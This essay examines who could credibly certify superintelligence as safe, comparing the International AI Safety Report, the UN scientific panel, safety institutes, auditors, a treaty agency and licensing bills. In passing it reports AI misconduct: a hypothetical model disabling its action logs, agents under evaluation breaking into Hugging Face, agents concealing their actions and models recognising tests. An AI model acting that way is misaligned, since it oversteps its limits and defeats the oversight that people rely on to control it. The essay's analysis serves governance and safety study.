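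In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list essays that go further. In 2024 they argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In 2025 they argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across the board, is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability leads to sudden impacts. That is a problem for anyone who wants to certify superintelligence, because a certifier needs to know when a system has become capable enough to require a certificate.

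Some contributors fit neither group. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser and former White House science official, told the Indian summit that she stays involved because the Report covers a broad range of risks. She worries less about any single danger than about harms such as job losses and manipulation accumulating until they damage democracy.

The chair included people who disagree with him, and at least one of them has influenced the text. According to Ali, Kapoor led a section of the first edition on openly available AI models. He argued that the relevant risk is how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. For example, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, but Kapoor pointed out that the same information was on Wikipedia. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues give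 a reason to worry despite this argument. They report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

The range of views still isn't representative of the field. The chair chose all 24 senior advisers, four of whom signed the statement on superintelligence. Nobody has published a survey of what the contributors as a whole believe, so it would be a mistake to treat a sentence they all accepted as the settled opinion of AI scientists.

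### One person's judgment

The main objection to the model is that the finished text depends on what one man thinks is reasonable. Bengio expresses strong opinions about AI in public. In September 2026, he told members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A reader who disagrees might reasonably wonder how he would treat evidence against his views.

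At the summit, the chair said that everyone is biased, himself included, and that a report needs a group of people who can catch one another's unsupported claims. The UK government's 2024 rules for the Report support this by requiring the names of the writers and senior advisers to be public and by letting panel members record their disagreement in print. The second edition also names about 70 informal reviewers. If the chair misrepresented the evidence, many well-informed people would notice, and most of them don't depend on him for their jobs.

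This reply works well for factual errors, because if a writer misreports a study, any of those people can point to it. It works less well for emphasis, which the Irish nominee complained about. No one can look up how pessimistic a report should be, or how much space it should give to an unlikely but terrible possibility, so under these rules the chair decides. The published names don't help much with this either, since they don't show which comments he accepted.

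The doubters' behaviour is probably better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to the first edition and returned for the second, while they continued to argue in public against the sort of prohibition the chair had endorsed. They could easily have left and written a damaging essay about why. They stayed, which suggests they thought the text treated their side fairly, though they may have preferred an imperfect report to one written without them.

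### Why a good summary is not a verdict

All this is a good reason to trust the Report as a summary of the evidence, but most of its strengths disappear if someone asks the chair for a yes-or-no answer.

Disagreement among the contributors is useful in a summary because the writers can describe all the positions. Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Narayanan and Hinton could both accept that sentence, and it is an honest account of what scientists know. But it would be of little help to a minister deciding whether to lift a prohibition on superintelligence. To give the minister an answer, the chair would have to choose between his colleagues, and the losing side's view would appear in a footnote at best.

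Bengio's standard of rigour causes another difficulty. He told the summit that scientists should not make a claim in an official document if it could be false. By that standard, the writers could not currently say whether superintelligence can be built safely. In a summary, they can leave the question open. But the statement on superintelligence would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely, so if the writers were certifiers, leaving the question open would amount to saying no. People who want a prohibition may be happy with that, but the writers would be making policy by declining to comment.

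Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If the writers underestimate how quickly AI is improving, they can correct themselves in the next update, as they did in October 2025. But if they wrongly approved a system, a company might build it before they corrected the mistake.

Bengio doesn't seem to want scientists to make policy choices. At the summit, he went no further than suggesting that they could add policy options to their findings, with the likely consequences of each, including the consequences of doing nothing. Policymakers would still have to weigh competing values and interests. "We shouldn't make those choices," he said, "but we can help make it easy for policymakers."

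## The case for a panel set up by all governments

If scientists shouldn't make the policy choices, governments have to, but the Report's chair hears from the nominees of only about 30 governments, while the United Nations has 193 member states. Anyone who thinks a worldwide verdict on superintelligence needs a worldwide mandate can now point to the UN panel. Like the Report's writers, its 40 members review evidence and haven't been asked to certify anything. But the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, appointed them, whereas a British minister picked the Report's chair.

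### Why the mandate might have to be worldwide

One argument is that if a company lost control of a superintelligence, people in Uganda might be in as much danger as people in California, so it seems unfair for only one of their governments to have a say in whether to allow it. The governments closest to the technology also have the most to gain from allowing it. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and most other countries depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit.

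The practical argument is stronger. A prohibition on superintelligence only works if every country that could build it obeys, and those countries all need to agree on when the prohibition ends. Suppose the Report found that scientists now considered superintelligence safe to build, and American companies started work the next day. Chinese officials might wonder why they should trust a finding from a project hosted by an American ally, and whether the prohibition had been a trick to slow China down. If the Report found the opposite, a government that had never nominated anyone could reply that it had no part in the finding. Both objections would be harder to make if every government had helped set up the panel responsible for the finding.

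The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries at the UN, told the General Assembly that its members need impartial scientific guidance to manage AI's risks and design their own policies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, published in Tech Policy Press, defends the panel and contrasts it with a G7 summit at which heads of state sat down with technology executives while everyone else looked on.

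A panel that draws on scientists from every region is less likely to mistake the shared assumptions of a few laboratories for the view of the whole field. A sceptic could answer that the evidence is the same in every country, so all governments should have a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence but not in what the research shows. That would be right if the research gave a clear answer, but it is less convincing for a condition as loose as "broad scientific consensus", because someone has to decide whose opinions count.

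### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The panel's legal basis is resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also sets up an annual conference on AI governance. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can add briefs on particular subjects.

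The UN's open call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a seat. The Secretary-General chose a list of 40, mainly for their expertise but also for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. He had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but did not have to accept them. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply.

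As part of their nomination, candidates for the panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. The Report's rules contain no such procedure. Members also become UN "experts on mission", which means they promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. They elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and chose Bengio and Maria Ressa.

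The panel's membership is more varied than that of any body the AI summits produced. Eight members come from African countries, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda, which have no nominees on the Report's advisory panel. But members do not always work in their home countries, so the panel represents the world's nationalities better than its universities. According to their United Nations biographies, four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches at Washington University in St. Louis. Researchers abroad may still know their own countries' problems very well, and many moved because the jobs were there.

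Two clauses in the resolution would matter a great deal in certification. One limits the panel to non-military AI. A secret military programme is among the likelier places for a government to attempt superintelligence, so a worldwide verdict that left out such programmes would miss much of the danger. The other clause lets the General Assembly decide in 2027 whether the panel continues, although the members' terms run until February 2029. The resolution has no procedure for dismissing a member whose findings a government dislikes, but if enough governments disliked the findings, they could let the whole panel lapse.

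### The vote on the members

The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote on appointing its members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that she also said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

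The American objection came at a strange time, since the delegation had not asked for a vote in August, when the General Assembly set up the panel. At that same meeting it did demand a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Perhaps the Americans changed their minds over the winter, or perhaps they thought the panel was worth opposing only once it had members.

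The objection also doesn't fit the panel very well, since its members can't set rules for anyone, but it would fit a certifier much better. A finding that lifted a prohibition on superintelligence would be governance by any definition, and a government that considers an annual literature review an overreach is unlikely to accept it. The General Assembly couldn't force American companies to comply either. The United States, which has most of the computing power, voted against the panel, and its consent would matter more in certification than that of the other 192 member states.

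Supporters call the panel the creation of all 193 states. That is fair for the resolution that set it up, since no state called for a vote on it. It is less accurate for the choice of members, because 72 states did not vote on them. Small delegations miss votes for many reasons, so the missing votes probably mean little.

Ukraine's representative said it abstained because the expert Russia had nominated had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. The only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, who manages work on "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not reject one and accept the rest. The single vote protected the members from bargaining over individual seats, but it also meant that nobody outside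 the Secretary-General's office had to answer the complaint.

### The older model: the climate panel

Governments already had a worldwide scientific panel to copy, the IPCC, and they take part in nearly every stage of its work:

1. A plenary of all the member governments sets the procedures, and governments help to define the questions that a report will address.
2. Governments nominate scientists as authors, and a leadership body that the governments appoint selects from the nominees.
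3. The scientists assess the published research and write the full report. Governments review the drafts, but the authors are responsible for the conclusions.
4. The authors write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through it line by line and have to approve every sentence.

Tony Oweke, a fellow at a US think tank who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, explains the reasoning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Too much government influence over scientists can make the findings less credible, but governments with no influence may ignore the findings. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity try to manage both risks by giving governments and scientists separate jobs.

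An invented example shows how the last step can weaken a finding. Suppose the UN panel worked like the IPCC and its authors had written, "No developer can currently show that it could control a system far more capable than people." A delegate whose country has large AI companies objects that "show" is too strict, and proposes saying that developers "are improving their methods of control". Another delegate, whose country wants access to the technology, asks for a mention of its benefits. A third, from a country with no AI industry and a nervous public, wants to leave the sentence alone. They settle on "Current methods for controlling highly capable systems have limitations, and further research is needed." The scientists can't call this false, but a minister who read it would not learn that no developer can yet show it could control such a system.

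Once every government in the room has accepted a sentence, it will be awkward for any of them to claim later that foreign scientists made it up. This is most useful when a finding is unwelcome. A bland sentence that nearly all governments have approved may be a better basis for a treaty than a frank one that twenty of them dispute. The Report's writers can't offer this, because governments don't approve their text. Approval doesn't oblige a government to act, though, and a new government can repudiate what the previous one approved.

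The other drawback is that the process is slow. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to a study that the UN panel cites. Even at the slower rate, tasks would become more than a thousand times longer within one six-year cycle. The trend may well not hold for that long, but a summary that delegates finished negotiating after six years would still describe systems that companies had replaced long before.

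Slowness would be less of a problem in certification, because the prohibition would remain in force while the governments argued. The danger is that a government would get impatient and leave. Dilution would be worse, because delegates who bargain over a certificate can trade it for other things. A country might drop its doubts about safety in return for access to the technology, and the certificate would then record a deal between governments rather than a scientific finding.

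The General Assembly adopted only half of this model. Governments approved the list of members but don't approve the text. This lets the members write quickly and frankly, but no government has committed itself to anything they write. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have at least a tenuous link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and that richer countries fervently opposed this.

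### Who sets the panel's rules

Without a plenary, the panel also has no obvious body to set its procedures. The governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, and in Oweke's account they settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. The resolution doesn't explain how the panel should adopt rules of procedure, and it contains nothing like the Report's dissent note.

On the day of the vote, the British government answered that the members should write the rules themselves. Its representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. This is a good but incomplete answer. Scientists probably know more than diplomats about weighing evidence, and a plenary would bring back the government influence that the panel was supposed to avoid.

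But the rules have to be published. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that readers still couldn't tell how the panel reached conclusions when its members disagreed. Their article for Tech Policy Press, written by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, is the most detailed criticism of the panel so far. The preliminary report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether 25 or 39 members accepted a given sentence. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and that the report obscures the disagreements.

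In the panel's defence, its members had worked together for only about three months, mostly in more than 60 online meetings, and they called the result preliminary. They plan to publish the next annual report in time for a conference in New York in May 2027, which leaves time to settle the procedures. The problem would be much more serious if they had to certify anything, because a panel that hasn't explained what it means by consensus among its own 40 members can't credibly announce a consensus on behalf of everyone else.

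Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's evidence. The panel warns that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on developers' figures for what those systems can do. Its members could reasonably reply that often nobody else has the figures. That may be an acceptable excuse in a review of published research, but a certifier would need some way to check the figures.

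Their third complaint is that the panel gives catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing AI. The Irish nominee made a similar objection to the Report. They don't doubt the members' integrity, but they note that the emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members, and they want the panel to explain how it ranks its subjects.

### Employers, donors and staff

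Rich and poor countries agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work for large American ones: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke therefore doubts that the panel can be insulated from the industry.

Some proposals would have kept people with industry ties off the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but would have allowed a few industry specialists in the working groups. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* describes a civil society submission that would have excluded industry-backed people but let the panel consult companies on clear terms. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members from any one employer, but did not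 limit the total number from industry.

There is a reasonable case for including company employees. Companies do much of the most advanced work, and a panel with only second-hand knowledge of it would make different mistakes. The four employees also can't outvote the other 36 members. But the resolution only requires members to disclose their interests and doesn't mention recusal, so an employee of Google DeepMind or Meta could help write a brief about a failure at OpenAI, a direct competitor. According to the United Nations, Guterres told the members that safeguards against conflicts of interest would help keep their advice "impartial and trusted". However, as of July the UN had not published the members' declarations, so outsiders could look up where a member worked but not what shares or grants they had.

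The panel's funding raises similar questions. The resolution gives it no new budget. It asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invites governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. They point out that the list gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from in-kind support. They add that this is not evidence of capture.

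Spain illustrates why it would be useful to know how much each donor gave. Its diplomats helped to steer the resolution through the General Assembly, the panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid, and the government is a donor. This would look like ordinary enthusiasm if Spain had paid only for a conference hall, but a reader might want to look more closely if it had paid for half of the panel's work. Pooled funding, one of the remedies that Tucker and colleagues propose, would make the size of each donation less important. Following their own advice, they disclose that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press also discloses that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

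The most serious charge came from the British news outlet Byline Times on 25 September 2026. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the "supposedly independent" panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI giants it has assessed, identified in the headline as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times exposed these ties.

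The allegation concerns an indirect connection through people who funded the companies, not payments from the companies. The concession that conflicts exist is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't establish that a donor influenced any finding. The panel's published work gives some evidence against the most obvious suspicion, that it would go easy on the companies. Four days before the article appeared, the panel's members published their brief on OpenAI's agents. In announcing the brief, the United Nations warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That warning would not have helped a donor protect an investment in OpenAI. Donors may have other motives, though, including a sincere belief that AI is extremely dangerous, and a harsh brief can't rule out influence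 of that kind. Detailed declarations of the sort Tucker and colleagues requested in July would have made the ties much easier to judge.

The panel's staff are a smaller worry. Oweke writes that governments didn't want to leave the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, partly because UN bodies compete for mandates and donations. The head of that office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from other UN agencies. To protect the text, the three people who help with drafting and editing answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation from the office, since it has policies of its own. But the current arrangement is already more explicit than anything in the Report's rules.

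### Two bodies, one scientist

The UN panel and the Report cover many of the same topics, so a government might be tempted to use each as a check on the other. If both concluded that superintelligence could be built safely, their agreement would look like two independent opinions.

The Report and the UN panel would not be independent of each other, because Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel. The UK government lists Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist in Madras, as India's nominee to the Report's advisory panel, and he also has a seat on the UN panel. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the UN panel's preliminary report. The "evidence dilemma", which the Report uses to frame the whole problem of regulating AI, also appears under the same name in the UN panel's executive summary.

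None of this implies bad intent, since few people are qualified to lead such work. Bengio also has much less power over the UN panel's work than over the Report. The panel's members elected him and Ressa to facilitate their work, and the resolution gives the co-chairs no final say over the text, so the other members could overrule him, which the Report's advisory panel can't do. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore some evidence that a conclusion is sound, but weaker evidence than it appears. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would mean that the UN panel's members had rejected a view their co-chair had approved in the Report.

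Some governments might eventually want one of the two bodies to certify superintelligence and the other to review the certificate. Bengio holds a post at each, so they would first have to ask him to give one up.

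## The case for a certifier with access to the systems and legal powers

Even if Bengio gave up one of his posts, the Report's writers and the UN panel's members would still be assessing only evidence that others had published or agreed to show them. On a third view, this disqualifies both bodies from certifying superintelligence, whoever appoints their members, and the job should go to an organisation that can examine the systems and order a company to stop.

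### What a literature review can't do

Suppose a company finishes training a model that outperforms the company's engineers at nearly everything. It hasn't released the model or published anything about it, but its staff use the model every day to design the next one. Then an engineer notices that the model has been switching off some of the software that records its actions.

A scientist writing the next edition of the Report would have nothing to cite about a problem in a company's unreleased model. If she heard a rumour and emailed the company, nobody there would have to reply. If an engineer told her about the problem in confidence, she would struggle to use the account, because the Report's rules require high-quality sources and an anonymous remark isn't one. Even if the Report published a warning the following February, the company could carry on, because it doesn't need the Report's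 permission. A certifier would need the power to inspect the model, make the engineer answer questions, and withdraw the company's permission to continue if the answers were bad.

Parts of this have already happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still under evaluation at OpenAI, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In a letter to US Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups want regulation, so they have a reason to put this strongly, but someone who relies on published work can't check their complaint.

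The best reply is that the statement's signatories asked for broad agreement among scientists, not for an inspection of a particular system, and reading what scientists have written is a sensible way to check for that agreement. This reply works if researchers one day publish a general method for controlling superintelligence that others can check for themselves, as mathematicians check a proof. It works badly if the agreement depends on how one company's system behaved in tests, because the company would keep much of that evidence confidential. Today's evidence about the safety of advanced AI is mostly about how particular systems behaved.

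### Four candidates

The main candidates for a certifier with legal powers and access to the systems are national testing institutes, private auditors, a treaty agency and a licensing regulator. They differ in what they can see, who pays them and who can refuse their requests.

| Candidate | What it can see | Who pays | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes, such as AISI and its US counterpart | Models and data that companies agree to share, sometimes before release | Its own government | Any company, and any other government |
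| Private auditors | Whatever the contract or the law entitles them to | Usually the company they audit | A company, unless the law requires an audit |
| Treaty agency | Large training runs and dangerous research in member countries | Presumably the member governments | Countries that stay out |
| Licensing regulator, as in the MONITOR Act | Models that developers submit for approval, through independent verifiers | Taxpayers, though developers might pay the verifiers | Nobody who wants to release a model in that country |

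### National institutes

AISI, which also hosts the Report's secretariat, gets access to models through agreements with the companies. The British government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that its agreement covered joint research and access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. The US institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic set up a framework for it to receive major new models before and after release. None of the announced terms oblige a company to hold back a model that worries the testers, which is why the House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British regulation.

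Critics object that these institutes depend on companies' goodwill and serve the governments that own them. Their best evidence is the US institute, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

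By November the institute still had no permanent leader, although the head of its parent body was filling in, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others think working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Even if that happened, officials in Beijing or Paris would have little reason to rely on a certificate from it.

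The institutes can fairly reply that they never offered to certify anything. When the British government launched AISI in November 2023, its founding document stated that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Relying on goodwill also has advantages, since a company's engineers will probably speak more freely to testers who can't punish them. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the American institute more money and support, though it may prefer friendly testers to a regulator. These points support the institutes' role as testers, but they also more or less suggest that a certifier would need other powers.

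Goodwill also doesn't fully explain what happened in the United States in 2026. OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks because OpenAI had seen the government use export controls against its competitor Anthropic. So a government can get considerable compliance without a licensing law. But without one, officials don't have to apply a published standard or explain their decisions, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had passed a safety test or its maker had made a deal.

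### Private auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, which is broader than testing their models. A company might have a well-behaved model but security too weak to prevent its theft, and testing only the model would miss this.

The paper's contributors come from more than two dozen institutions. These include METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate companies' models, and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, so some of the people designing the audits could later carry them out. Others come from Mila and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and people from both have worked on the Report. This overlap is natural in a small field, but a government that hired private auditors to get away from the Report's circle of experts might end up with some of the same people.

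Voluntary auditing is about to begin in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

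Under this arrangement, each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and the auditor knows that the company will decide whether to renew the contract. The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate, including the Future of Life Institute, had already argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

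Members of Congress have tried to deal with the problem by putting the government between the company and its auditor:

- Under a draft bill of June 2026, large developers would have to retain auditors licensed and overseen by the head of the US institute, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the Commerce Secretary would appoint that head, and the institute could receive $100 million a year, ten times what it gets now.
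- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, kept the licences. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that a company was using only internally, according to a forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the new industry was still independent of the companies.

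*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes how the two representatives' scheme would work. Verifiers would monitor a company continuously and report to the US institute at least twice a year. If a verifier decided that a product was too risky to launch, state and federal attorneys general could go to court to stop it. That would make auditors much more like certifiers, although a judge would make the decision to refuse. The weak point would be the licences, because auditors who depend on a political appointee for their right to work could come under pressure from the government instead of the company.

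### A treaty agency

American auditors have no authority over a laboratory in Shanghai. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to address this problem. At first, its inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training models above the agreed limits or doing banned research. This is much easier than judging whether a system is safe, and it doesn't require a theory of how AI systems behave. Scher and colleagues consider verification essential because the countries involved don't trust one another.

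Deciding whether to end the halt is harder. The treaty is meant to hold back superintelligence until AI development can proceed "without these risks", which for Scher and colleagues include human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. That goes further than the statement's scientific condition. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted might count as safe and controllable, yet it could still give one country power over all the others. Inspectors could not learn from access to the model whether the other countries could accept that. Governments would have to decide, which is a reason to put a council of governments in charge, as the draft does. However, some council members would be judging a technology they were eager to build.

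The agency also doesn't exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement is missing, and the two countries they want to lead it are the ones that could most easily refuse. The US government voted against the UN panel, which can only write reports, so it is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into American data centres soon.

### A licensing regulator

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is the closest any American legislator has come to proposing a certifier. The act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one, and independent verifiers would test the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already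 does.

Hashim and colleagues compare this proposal with two others before Congress, a revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none is law. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. They judge the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, to be the strongest of the three. Under it, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models themselves, and developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties without anyone intending it. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved.

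For superintelligence, the timing of permission matters a great deal. Medicines are normally licensed before release, and a medicine can't affect the public while it sits in a warehouse. But the agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems while they were still under evaluation, so a regulator who waited for a release application would have been too late. The statement's signatories want to prohibit development for much the same reason. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, approval under the MONITOR Act comes at release, whereas the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Even that may be too late for a system that becomes dangerous during training.

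A national regulator would have the clearest powers of the four candidates, but only at home. American companies could challenge its decisions and lobby to change the law, but Chinese companies could ignore the regulator if they didn't sell in the United States. The regulator would also sit in a department whose main job is to promote American business, and a Commerce Secretary who thought China was about to win the AI race might sign a licence that the testers had advised against.

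The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given how quickly AI is advancing.

### Whether anyone could certify now

Access and legal powers are useful only to a certifier who knows what to look for. There is a serious case, supported mainly by the UN panel's findings, that nobody knows this yet.

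In its September brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI treated the Hugging Face breach as an example of safeguards falling behind, which it had warned about in July. Bengio explained that researchers had long expected a loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This time, all three were present in a real system. The panel's simplest explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which an inspector could have caught. The panel worried more about agents that hide what they are doing. It left open whether safeguards designed today would still work once agents could understand and plan around them.

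AI models increasingly recognise tests, which undermines the usual logic of inspection. A bridge doesn't change its behaviour when an engineer examines it, but an AI model might. Even a licensing regulator with every legal power could therefore watch a model pass a test and learn very little. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offer useful practices, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. In her view, people need assurance about the whole system, meaning the AI and everything around it, so a certificate for the model alone would cover too little.

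The panel members refused to treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that the systems would stay controllable, but they didn't claim that certification is impossible. Their findings concern the agents and safeguards of 2026, and better methods might come quickly.

The Washington Examiner article starts from a similar observation but reaches a different conclusion. Its reason why Congress shouldn't just fund the US institute to run the tests is that "the tests don't exist yet." That may be a reason to license several private organisations and see which develops good tests. But until the tests exist, a private verifier can't honestly pass a superintelligence either, and one that depends on companies for its income has more reason to pretend otherwise.

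Setting up a certifier early could still be useful. Refusing a licence requires much less knowledge than granting one, because the regulator only has to show that the developer hasn't made its case. A regulator in 2026 could refuse every application to build superintelligence based on the panel's brief. It could also certify smaller things, such as whether a company had secured its test environment, which would have been useful to know at OpenAI that summer. But ministers or investors might mistake a certificate for the test environment as one for the system inside it.

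### What would be left for the Report

All four candidates would need some kind of scientific assessment, though for different purposes.

National institutes would need a certifier to put their results side by side. AISI's testers know what they found in the models they were given, and the Report can compare those findings with research from elsewhere. But it can't synthesise unpublished results, so the Report is also worse because the American institute doesn't publish its results.

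Private auditors check whether a company meets a standard, but someone also has to know whether meeting it makes people safer. If auditors confirmed that all six companies had followed their own rules and incidents still happened every few months, the International AI Safety Report would be well placed to point out that the rules were the problem.

The council in the draft treaty would have the most use for an assessment, because its members would have to decide when to end the halt and would want an account of the evidence that none of their own companies had written. The Report could supply one, but its British host and ownership might make the Chinese government reluctant to accept it. The UN panel would probably be easier for both sides to accept.

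A licensing regulator would need criteria, and people often suggest that scientists should set them. The Report's writers could supply evidence for the criteria, but the 2024 rules bar them from recommending policy, so somebody else would have to choose the pass mark. If the writers found that the best available test misses a third of the cases in which a model hides what it is doing, they could report that figure, how sure they are of it, and whether other experts dispute it. Whether a country should license a superintelligence that has passed that test would still depend on how much risk the country will accept and what it hopes to gain.

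The regulator would also have to keep the writers away from individual applications. A company it refused would search the latest edition for the most optimistic sentence and cite it in its appeal. If the writers expected this, they would find it harder to write that sentence honestly.

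## The chair's appointment, his other roles and the money

A company that couldn't win its appeal on the science would probably try to discredit the scientists. Its lawyers would look up who had appointed the Report's chair, who paid his institute and what he had said in public. Bengio has ties to the British, Canadian and German governments, to a research fund that AI companies help to pay for, and to the campaign against superintelligence. Most of these ties are public, and many are ordinary for a scientist of his standing. The important questions about each tie are which kind of independence it affects, what safeguard exists, and whether an outsider can check that the safeguard works.

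### Chosen by a minister

In its April 2025 notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology calls Bengio a "direct Ministerial Appointment". In British government, this normally means that a minister chose someone without the open competition that most chairs of public bodies go through. The minister didn't have to advertise the job or explain the choice, so outsiders can check that Bengio was appointed and for how long, but not who else the minister considered or whether anyone looked at his other interests first.

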